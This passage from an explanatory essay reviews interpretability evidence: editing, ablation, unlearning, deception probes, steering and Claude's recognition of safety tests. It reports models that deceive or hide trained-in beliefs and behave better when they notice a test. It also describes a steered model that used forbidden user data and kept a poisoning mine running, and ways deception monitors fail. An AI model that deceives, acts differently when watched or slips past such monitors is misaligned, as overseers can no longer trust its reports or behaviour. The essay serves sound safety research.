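There was little variation for tracing to explain in this first test, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left more for tracing to explain, but it never explained more than another 3.2%. Tracing helped most clearly when the task closely resembled it, with the model edited to give the right answer when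 noise was added to the subject.

Hase and colleagues think causal tracing answers a different question from editing, and they don't conclude that it is wrong. In their view, tracing shows where the model carries information about the answer, while editing depends on where a change would best alter the answer. Suppose layer 16 gives the right answer a lead of 4 logits. An edit that makes layer 6 add 10 logits to a wrong answer will change the output, although layer 16 still does what it did before. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) similarly treats the choice of which parameters to update in unlearning as a separate decision.

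Tracing was still useful on average. It pointed to the MLPs at the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens. But tracing an individual fact did not predict the best layer for editing that fact. The experiments covered only short English prompts and two fairly small models, so other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

### When random heads work as well

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined a case where the evidence for a location looked much stronger. They trained a probe (a simple classifier) on the output of each of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish true answers from false ones, then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. Adding a fixed vector to the output of those heads produced answers that scored higher on a combined measure of truthfulness and informativeness than doing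 the same at 16 random heads.

But the vectors came from the same activations that Wang and Veitch had used to select the heads, so a head with a poor probe tended to get a poor vector too. To compare the locations fairly, they trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Random sets then often did as well as the selected set, and both came close to the result of training the output matrices of every head.

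They also tried editing 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of them worked about as well as the full set, though none of the five had an accurate probe. An experimenter who had tested only one of the five could easily have claimed that truthfulness was located there, but a successful edit shows only that the behaviour can be changed from that head, as it could from at least four others.

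Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that methods like causal tracing are a poor guide to editing, but argue that a better account of the mechanism can help. They distinguish the layers that look up a fact about a subject from the later components that turn it into an answer. Tracing effects on the output tends to find the later components, and an edit to only those leaves the fact available to any other component that can read it.

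One study edited facts about which sport an athlete plays, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers located the layers that look up these facts by finding where probes for the right sport quickly became more accurate, then trained only those layers to give a different sport. When the question changed to multiple choice, these edits carried over much better than edits made elsewhere, by more than 40 percentage points in one experiment. Probes also found less of the original answer in the edited model. That is weaker evidence than the multiple-choice result, which didn't depend on probes, because probes had helped to choose the layers.

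A researcher needs more than an edit that changes a behaviour to claim that a head or layer is responsible for it. Ablating the part should damage the behaviour more than ablating comparable parts does, and more than it damages other tasks. Many of the circuits Li and Subramani studied failed this test. The part's activity on unmodified runs should also predict when the behaviour occurs. Edits that still work when the question changes, as in the sports experiment, add support.

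### What a null result supports

If ablating a head doesn't change the model's answers, the model doesn't need that head on the prompts tested, but the head may still play a role that self-repair hides. If the answers still don't change when the researcher holds the later components at their normal outputs, self-repair doesn't explain why they stayed the same.

The head may also be a backup, so the researcher should repeat the ablation after removing the components already known to matter. Gong and colleagues found heads this way and added them to an incomplete circuit for the Mary-and-John task, which reduced the circuit's measured incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

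An average effect can also hide a component's role. If a head raises the right answer's logit by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its average effect is zero. The researcher should look at the size of the change on each prompt as well as the mean.

Detecting a head's role in rare behaviour takes far more prompts than most ablation studies use. If a head matters on a fraction *q* of prompts, the chance that *n* random prompts include no such case is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*q*. If removing a head has no effect on 300 random prompts, a researcher can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that the head matters on at most about 1% of prompts. To have a 95% chance of including a behaviour that appears once in a million prompts, the researcher would need about three million random prompts.

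The claim that a model has no other route to a behaviour is even harder to support. If three separate routes can each produce the behaviour, blocking any one or two of them does not remove it. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three, and current models have many more heads. Nobody can test every combination, and a route may also pass through MLPs.

A more practical approach is to block the known route, search the damaged model for whatever now produces the behaviour, block that too, and repeat until the behaviour stops. The researcher then has to check that the model still performs well on unrelated tasks, because ablating so many parts could stop the behaviour just by damaging the model overall.

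It also helps to run the same search on a model known to have a second route. If the search misses that route, finding none in another model is weak evidence that none exists. Even a thorough search covers only the model's present weights, and further training can repair a route or build a new one.

### Relearning after pruning

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained small models to label names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names, deleted the top half by setting their weights to zero, and retrained the model on the same task. The table gives F1 scores for the whole task.

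| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons removed | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons removed | DistilGPT2, random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After removal | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 passes through the training data | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 passes | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all of its ability after the removal, but soon regained most of it with retraining. Before the removal, the neurons that responded most to place names were concentrated in the last layer. After retraining, they were most common two layers earlier. The neurons that came to respond to place names had often responded to related words already. For example, one that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" came to respond to "Maltese" and "Damascus" as well. Lo and colleagues caution that the link between a neuron's old and new concepts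 is loose.

The experiment shows that a model can relearn a concept elsewhere after neurons are deleted, but not that the concept survived the deletion, because the retraining data contained labelled place names from which the model could learn it again. The original models needed only three passes through the data to learn the task, so recovery in two passes is not obviously faster than learning it the first time. Deleting half of a model's neurons is also very imprecise. In DistilGPT2, removing random neurons did more damage than removing the supposed place-name neurons, which casts doubt on how well the ranking identified the neurons needed for the task.

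### Suppressed for now

If a model still uses knowledge in some other way, that is stronger evidence that the knowledge has survived. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, looked for such use in transformers trained on an artificial language whose grammar they knew completely. Each symbol could be written in several equivalent ways. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on text that used only some of those ways, in one case three out of six.

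Soon the models almost never wrote the missing forms. But when one of those forms appeared earlier in a sequence, the models still treated it as equivalent to the others and used it to predict what came next. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training. Luo and colleagues saw a similar gap in a model that had learned two languages and then received further training in only one.

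The proposed explanation for the gap between suppression and the later decay of the representations is that the weights change in two ways. The steps that suppress a form all push in roughly the same direction, so *t* steps of size *η* move the weights a distance of about *ηt*. The decay comes from random steps that partly cancel, so *t* of them move the weights only about *η*√*t*. Moving a distance of 1 in steps of 0.01 takes 100 steps in the first case and 10,000 in the second. Consistent with this explanation, the time until suppression varied with 1/*η*, and the time until the representations decayed varied with 1/*η*².

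Luo and colleagues studied ordinary fine-tuning, but unlearning methods, which are meant to remove chosen knowledge without retraining the model from scratch, seem to have a similar weakness. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) identified hundreds of parameter vectors that encode particular concepts in two open models. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use, whereas directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that unlearning left activations in the first two-thirds of the layers almost unchanged and altered mainly the later ones.

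### Does unlearned knowledge return?

If unlearning only suppresses knowledge, later training for some other purpose may bring it back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews several cases where this happened even though the new training data contained none of the forgotten material. In one case, a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel reproduced it after training on general descriptions of the characters.

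Yoon and colleagues questioned the usual explanation for why further training brings back forgotten facts, which was that the new data concerned the same topic. They found that an earlier comparison supporting this view had given the on-topic data more training steps, and that most of the advantage disappeared with equal steps. In their own experiment, a model unlearned facts about ten invented authors, including their names. Training it on the names of other authors, in questions with the same wording, brought back the forgotten names much more readily than training it on other facts about the ten authors, even though those facts came in sentences that mentioned the ten by name. Rewording the material in many ways before unlearning it made the forgetting harder to reverse.

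*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible explanation, in which unlearning leaves behind structure from the original training that related data can strengthen again. The theory covers only knowledge acquired through fine-tuning, not pretraining. Newer methods also have this problem. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), which tries to make a model forget everything outside one chosen field, reports that a small amount of ordinary further training partly undid the forgetting.

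A rise in recall after further training still needs a comparison, since any model might learn or guess some of the answers. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the facts, after both have had the same further training:

leakage = recall of the unlearned model − recall of the model that never saw the facts.

If the first recalls 45% of the facts and the second 12%, the leakage is 33 points, and only those 33 points are evidence that the facts were not removed. The paper cites earlier work on image models in which further training restored forgotten abilities after most unlearning methods, but not in models retrained from scratch without the data. Retraining a large language model from scratch is usually too expensive, so most studies use a weaker comparison.

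### Does it help to know where the knowledge is?

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) controlled where two models learned facts about invented authors by allowing only a random 10% of the vectors in the MLPs' output matrices to change. They then unlearned the facts either in that region or in another random region of the same size. Across four unlearning methods, targeting the region where the facts were learned gave no significantly better balance between forgetting the target facts and keeping the rest (every *p*-value was above 0.3). With five repetitions per condition, they could have missed a small benefit, but the differences were slight and sometimes favoured the other region.

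In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about location. They stored personal details of invented people in known sets of individual weights and tested three current unlearning methods. None targeted the right weights. The best distinguished them from the other weights with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than guessing. A simple method given the location scored 0.915.

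After further training on other people's details, models treated with the method that used the known location leaked the fewest forgotten email addresses. But for phone and licence numbers, the best ordinary method prevented leaks just as well. The two methods also used different training objectives, so using the location may not explain the whole difference.

The two studies can be reconciled because Lee and colleagues measured forgetting immediately, while Boglioni and colleagues also measured whether it lasted. Suppose the original weights add 1 to a forbidden answer's score. Unlearning can set those weights to zero or train other weights to subtract 1. Both initially give the same output, but further training that disturbs the subtraction will bring the answer back. The sports experiment by Guo and colleagues fits this account. When they retrained edited models on half of the original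 facts, the models recovered as much as 63% of the other half after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. They could make this comparison on only one task, because the facts in the others were too easy or too hard to relearn whichever layers they had edited.

In the studies by Lee and Boglioni, the researchers had confined the knowledge to chosen weights. Ordinary training has no such restriction, so the knowledge may be spread widely or mixed with things the model should keep. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and methods fixed and varied only the model. Models that represented different things more separately lost less of what they were meant to keep. Success in removing knowledge from one model is therefore limited evidence about another.

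A developer can support the claim that a model no longer gives dangerous answers by testing its outputs. To show that the knowledge behind those answers is gone, the developer needs to test the model again after the kinds of further training it is likely to receive and, where possible, compare it with a model that never had the knowledge. This matters most for models with downloadable weights, since anyone can train them further.

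### Claims that one part can settle

Some claims need no confirmation in the running system. For example, the copying test on the name movers measures what a head would write if it attended to a certain token, and the result holds even if the model never uses the head that way.

One success, such as an edit to any of the five heads that Wang and Veitch found, is enough to show that a route exists. Likewise, one well-controlled recovery of supposedly erased knowledge is enough to show that it was not gone, but a failed attempt doesn't rule out that another would succeed.

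A few claims that one part has no effect on another need no experiment, because they follow from how the model is built. Within a single pass, a head in the last layer can't influence a head in an earlier one, and a direction that the next matrix maps to zero can't affect anything through that matrix. These claims hold for every possible input, which no number of ablations could establish.

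## Claims about detectors and steering directions

Developers would like to monitor a language model with probes, which detect properties such as dishonesty from its internal activations, and to change its behaviour by pushing those activations in a chosen direction. Researchers usually develop both tools on small, tidy datasets and must then show that the tools work when the model is running normally.

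### What a probe measures

To train a probe, researchers run the model on labelled examples and record its activations at one layer. For a text with activations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, one for each token, a simple probe calculates

score = (*w* · *x*₁ + … + *w* · *x*ₙ) / *n* + *b*.

Training adjusts *w* and *b* so that examples with the property score high and the others score low. The researcher then chooses a threshold, and the probe flags any text that scores above it.

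An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the label, but the model may not use that information. The probe may also be detecting something that is only correlated with the labeled property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that really responds to how common each word is.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses a piece of information by removing it. They trained a linear probe on BERT's activations, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until new probes did no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted words correctly, compared with its normal 94%. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

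| Property | Commonest label | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (detailed) | 13% | 90% | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 32% | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name | 86% | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 59% | 85% | 94% | 94% |

The probe could find the start of a phrase quite well, but removing that information did not harm BERT's word predictions. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT may still have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the word BERT had to predict, removing the boundary information lowered its accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%.

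A probe can also mix information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B and split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder. They told the model to answer factual questions deceptively and removed a set of features *S* by calculating

*h*′ = *h* − Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, summed over the features in *S*,

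where *h* is the activation, *f*ᵢ is how active a feature is and *d*ᵢ is its direction. Removing 16 features that ranked highly both in the probe's weights and in their influence on the answer changed 13% of the answers. Removing features that ranked highly only in the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

The gap was narrower, 12% against 8.5%, when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. They had also picked the first group partly for its influence on the answer, so removing it should have changed more answers. A feature can have a large weight in the probe but hardly ever be active. When they instead chose the features that contributed most to the probe's scores, removing 16 of them changed 17.6% of the answers. This probe evidently drew heavily on features the model uses, but its weights alone were a poor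 guide to which ones.

Even when a direction predicts a behaviour significantly better than chance, ablating it may not change that behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked for directions associated with a model giving up its answer. In one model the direction scored 0.632, significantly better than chance, but ablating it had no effect on behaviour. Ablating a direction that scored 0.710 in a second model also had no effect, while ablating one that scored 0.778 in a third reduced the share of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Stronger probes may be more likely to find directions that affect behaviour, but three models are too few to establish a cut-off.

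For monitoring, it may not matter whether the model uses the property, just as a barometer helps to forecast rain without causing it. But a monitor that relies on a correlation works only where the correlation holds, so it needs testing on the kind of text it will process in deployment.

### Probes for deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published the best-known probe for strategic deception in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe its training in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The Apollo researchers inserted each of a set of simple factual statements as the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive person. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe is trained on "The blue whale is the" without the ending and has to learn from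 the effect of the instruction.

The probe transferred surprisingly well to scenarios in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The probe's developers also reported that it sometimes flagged completely honest responses, and that small changes, such as reading a different layer, could greatly affect how much deception it caught at the chosen threshold.

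When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they could match the published detection rate only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe classifies a response by its average score over tokens, but the code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens. With a threshold based on whole responses, detection in the role-playing scenario fell from 96% to 73.2%.

Even a false-alarm rate of 1% may be too high for routine monitoring. If one response in a thousand is deceptive, 100,000 responses contain 100 deceptive ones. A probe that catches 73% of them will raise 73 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

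Natarajan and colleagues tested the same kind of probe on ten datasets of deception in Gemma 2 9B. Its AUROC averaged 0.689 and fell to 0.374, worse than guessing, on a dataset in which models under pressure contradicted facts they had learned. But probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so a researcher using any one of those nine could have reported an almost perfect detector.

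Natarajan and colleagues then trained 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. Their best single probe averaged 0.721. Choosing a different probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but they used the test results to choose, so 0.797 is an upper limit. They advise developers to decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it.

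These probes transfer poorly partly because they often detect obedience to instructions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. In one test, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the wrong one, "[11]", follows it. The Apollo probe's AUROC for ranking right answers above wrong ones was 0.170, where 0.5 is chance. All but one of the others also scored below 0.5, and that one did worse than chance on other tests.

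They also had models answer factual questions in character, for example as a flat-earther. The Apollo probe distinguished these false answers from an ordinary assistant's true ones with an AUROC of 0.862, but it could have done so just by recognising the instruction to play a flat-earther. When both answers followed that same instruction, its score fell to 0.438. (Whether a model playing a part is lying at all is debatable. Von Klinski and colleagues count any answer that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant.)

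Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe scored 0.976 on this last test and perfectly on three tests for misleading cues, including the one with brackets. Its training data included examples in which obeying meant giving a wrong answer, so obedience was not a reliable sign of truth. But the researchers had designed the data to remove these cues, and they expect others remain. In Gemma 4, one of the older probes was almost perfect on the same three tests but scored 0.171 on the answers given in character.

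Detecting lies that come from training seems to be harder still. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something. One treats the user as a woman, choosing feminine forms when it translates into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. The Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.85 on ordinary models prompted to lie and 0.52 on the trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of lies and honest answers classified correctly, so guessing would give 0.5. The probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so lies still tended to score higher than honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary conversations no longer separated them well.

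Training may not have caused that failure, because the Apollo probe also did badly when a prompt, rather than training, made the model hide the user's gender. A different probe, which reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?", had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version but a median of 0.65 on the trained models. Training probably did make the lies harder for that probe to detect.

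A second language model that read each model's written reasoning did best, at 0.82. That figure overstates its performance, because Cooney and colleagues had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though weaker signals may still help in a wider audit.

### Longer inputs at Google

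*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind prepared for a real product. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of them on short prompts, then tested them on long ones made by surrounding short requests with whole code repositories. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

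| How the detector combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention probe) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
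| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The plain average fails on long prompts because the harmless tokens far outnumber the harmful ones. Suppose a harmful request of 100 tokens scores 5 on each token, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. In a prompt of 400 tokens, the average is 0.5, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses the request.

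Taking the highest score avoids this but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold by chance, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and a prompt of 900,000 has a 59% chance. The ten-token window is a compromise, since a single odd token can't easily raise the average of the whole window.

Training on long prompts also worked, but Kramár and colleagues found that it took 22 times the resources. They chose the version with the ten-token window for further tests. It still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of those rewritten as stories. Combining a probe with a language model produced fewer errors than using either alone. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% in one configuration, to the language model. This work informed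 the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

Nobody could have told from the mean probe's results on short attacks that it would miss almost every long one. In Rosenblum's software-testing terms, the product sends the probe relevant inputs that the original tests didn't cover. Google could foresee that users would send long prompts, so it could build a test for them. But nobody has a collection of real cases in which a highly capable model lied to hide a goal of its own, so developers of deception probes have to guess what such cases will look like.

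### Steering

Steering uses a direction to change the model's behaviour. In the common method that Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied, the researcher collects pairs of examples with and without some behaviour and calculates

*v* = average of (*h*₊ − *h*₋) and *h*′ = *h* + *αv*.

Here *h*₊ and *h*₋ are the activations for the two examples in a pair, and *α* sets the strength. A negative *α* suppresses the behaviour.

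As with ablation, an average effect can hide opposite effects on different prompts. Braun cites earlier work in which steering helped on average but had the opposite effect on some prompts, and hardly affected some behaviours.

To find out why, Braun steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about its behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along *v*. Suppose one pair differs by (1, 0) and another by (−0.8, 0.6). The average difference, (0.1, 0.3), has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with each, so it represents neither well. Vectors built from seven styles of prompt pointed in different directions yet worked about equally well, which is a reason not to regard any one as the model's own representation of the behaviour. These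 results come from one fairly old model answering two-choice questions, so failure rates may differ for a current assistant.

Steering can also have a different effect from the one its label suggests. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 features of the truth direction from the model they had told to deceive, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The removal made the model more likely to say "False" but no more accurate.

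Removing a direction can also remove other information that shares it. Elazar and colleagues removed information about grammatical relations from BERT, then gave the model the correct labels and retrained its output layer to use them. Word-prediction accuracy recovered only to 74%, compared with 94% originally. The experiment deleted 738 directions, far more than steering normally changes.

Steering too strongly makes a model's text worse, as Braun notes, but fluent text does not show that the model's other abilities are intact. Tiwari and colleagues checked that the altered model still answered "True" or "False" every time and that its output probabilities had changed only modestly. Those checks are sensible for their experiment, but a developer who wants to leave steering on in a product would also need to test the model on unrelated tasks at the steering strength the product will use.

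### Suppressing the recognition of tests

Anthropic has used steering to check whether its models behave well partly because they recognise safety tests. The question arose with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research tested the model before its 2025 release and couldn't rule out that it had low rates of deception partly because it was aware of being tested (Fortune, 2025).

According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic compared the model at different stages of training and found that features it labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger. These features became active on a set of emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. When researchers suppressed such features, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

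Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes audits in which another AI model set up the scenarios. In one, the model had to train a content filter, and the best performer would be deployed. Some of the available data came from real users and was labelled "DO NOT USE". The unmodified model left that data out. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, the model used it and acknowledged that this violated the policy. In another audit, the unmodified model recognised a scenario about a polluting mine as a test and refused to take part. The steered model kept production going after learning that the runoff was poisoning villagers.

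Anthropic ran the audits both with these features suppressed and under control settings. A good control pushes the activations equally far in a direction unrelated to testing, to check whether the behaviour changes only because the activations are unnatural.

Anthropic also looked for evidence that didn't depend on steering. It ran an earlier version of the model ten times on each of 100 tempting scenarios and checked whether the features' natural activity predicted the model's behaviour. In runs where the model didn't mention being tested, the features distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance. So the features probably play some part in normal behaviour but explain little of the difference between good and bad runs.

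These results make it plausible that tests overstate how well the model behaves in ordinary use, but they don't show by how much. The feature might inhibit misbehaviour directly, or the inhibition might come from the model stating that it is in a test. Anthropic adds that recognising a test may make the model's ethical principles more salient, which wouldn't require any plan to deceive. Under every kind of suppression Anthropic tried, the model behaved about as well as, or better than, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1.

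Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes what appears to be Anthropic's account of repeating the experiment on that model. Suppressing the model's representation of being tested modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts and had little effect on other tests. The account suggests that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse. This would be a more reassuring explanation, because the model would do the same with real users, and suppression would remove a safeguard that the deployed model still has. Developers could investigate this by checking whether the same features activate on suspicious requests from real users.

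A small steering effect is ambiguous too. Mowshowitz reports that steering made Opus 4.6 talk less about being tested but had less effect on its unspoken awareness. If the model still recognised the tests, the experiment would understate how much that recognition matters. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic used three directions calculated from contrasting examples and found a modest effect on deception and important omissions, slightly larger than in earlier models. In 2026, the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use, and Anthropic again described the effects on behaviour as modest so far.

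### The whole model as a component

A language model is a component of a larger system, which may include a system prompt, tools, filters and users. Its behaviour can change sharply with that system. In experiments by von Klinski and colleagues, a one-sentence system prompt made a model deny facts that it stated correctly as an ordinary assistant. They kept only the questions on which this happened, so the experiments don't measure how often it happens.

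Tools add another difference. A model in a chat can refuse a harmful request in one sentence, but an agent may take dozens of actions and reach the harmful part only midway, as in the mining scenario. A developer would measure the effect of tools by giving the same model the same harmful goals as chat questions and as tasks with tools, then comparing how often it refuses and how much harm it does when it doesn't refuse. Without that comparison, a refusal rate measured in chat is weak evidence about the agent. Even an audit with tools may use an artificial scenario, and Anthropic says it also needs to see how the model acts in fully realistic, high-stakes ones.

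In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that safety does not belong to the model. They compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They think companies and policymakers wrongly assume otherwise when they put so much effort into testing models before release, fixing their refusals, restricting open models or looking for the amount of training compute at which models become dangerous.

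Google's experience supports part of this argument. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks partly because harmful requests closely resemble valuable defensive ones. A request to find the flaws in a program may come from its maintainer or from a thief, and the text often isn't enough for the model to distinguish them. Information about the user's account or permission to test the program could help, but it is part of the surrounding system.

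Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the system or deployment level, so a blanket rule for either is unhelpful. This seems right as practical advice and is compatible with much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about misuse. If a model lacks a dangerous ability even with good tools and a determined user, that limits the harm in every system that adds nothing stronger. If it has the ability but usually refuses to use it, the developer has to retest the refusals whenever the prompts, tools or users change.
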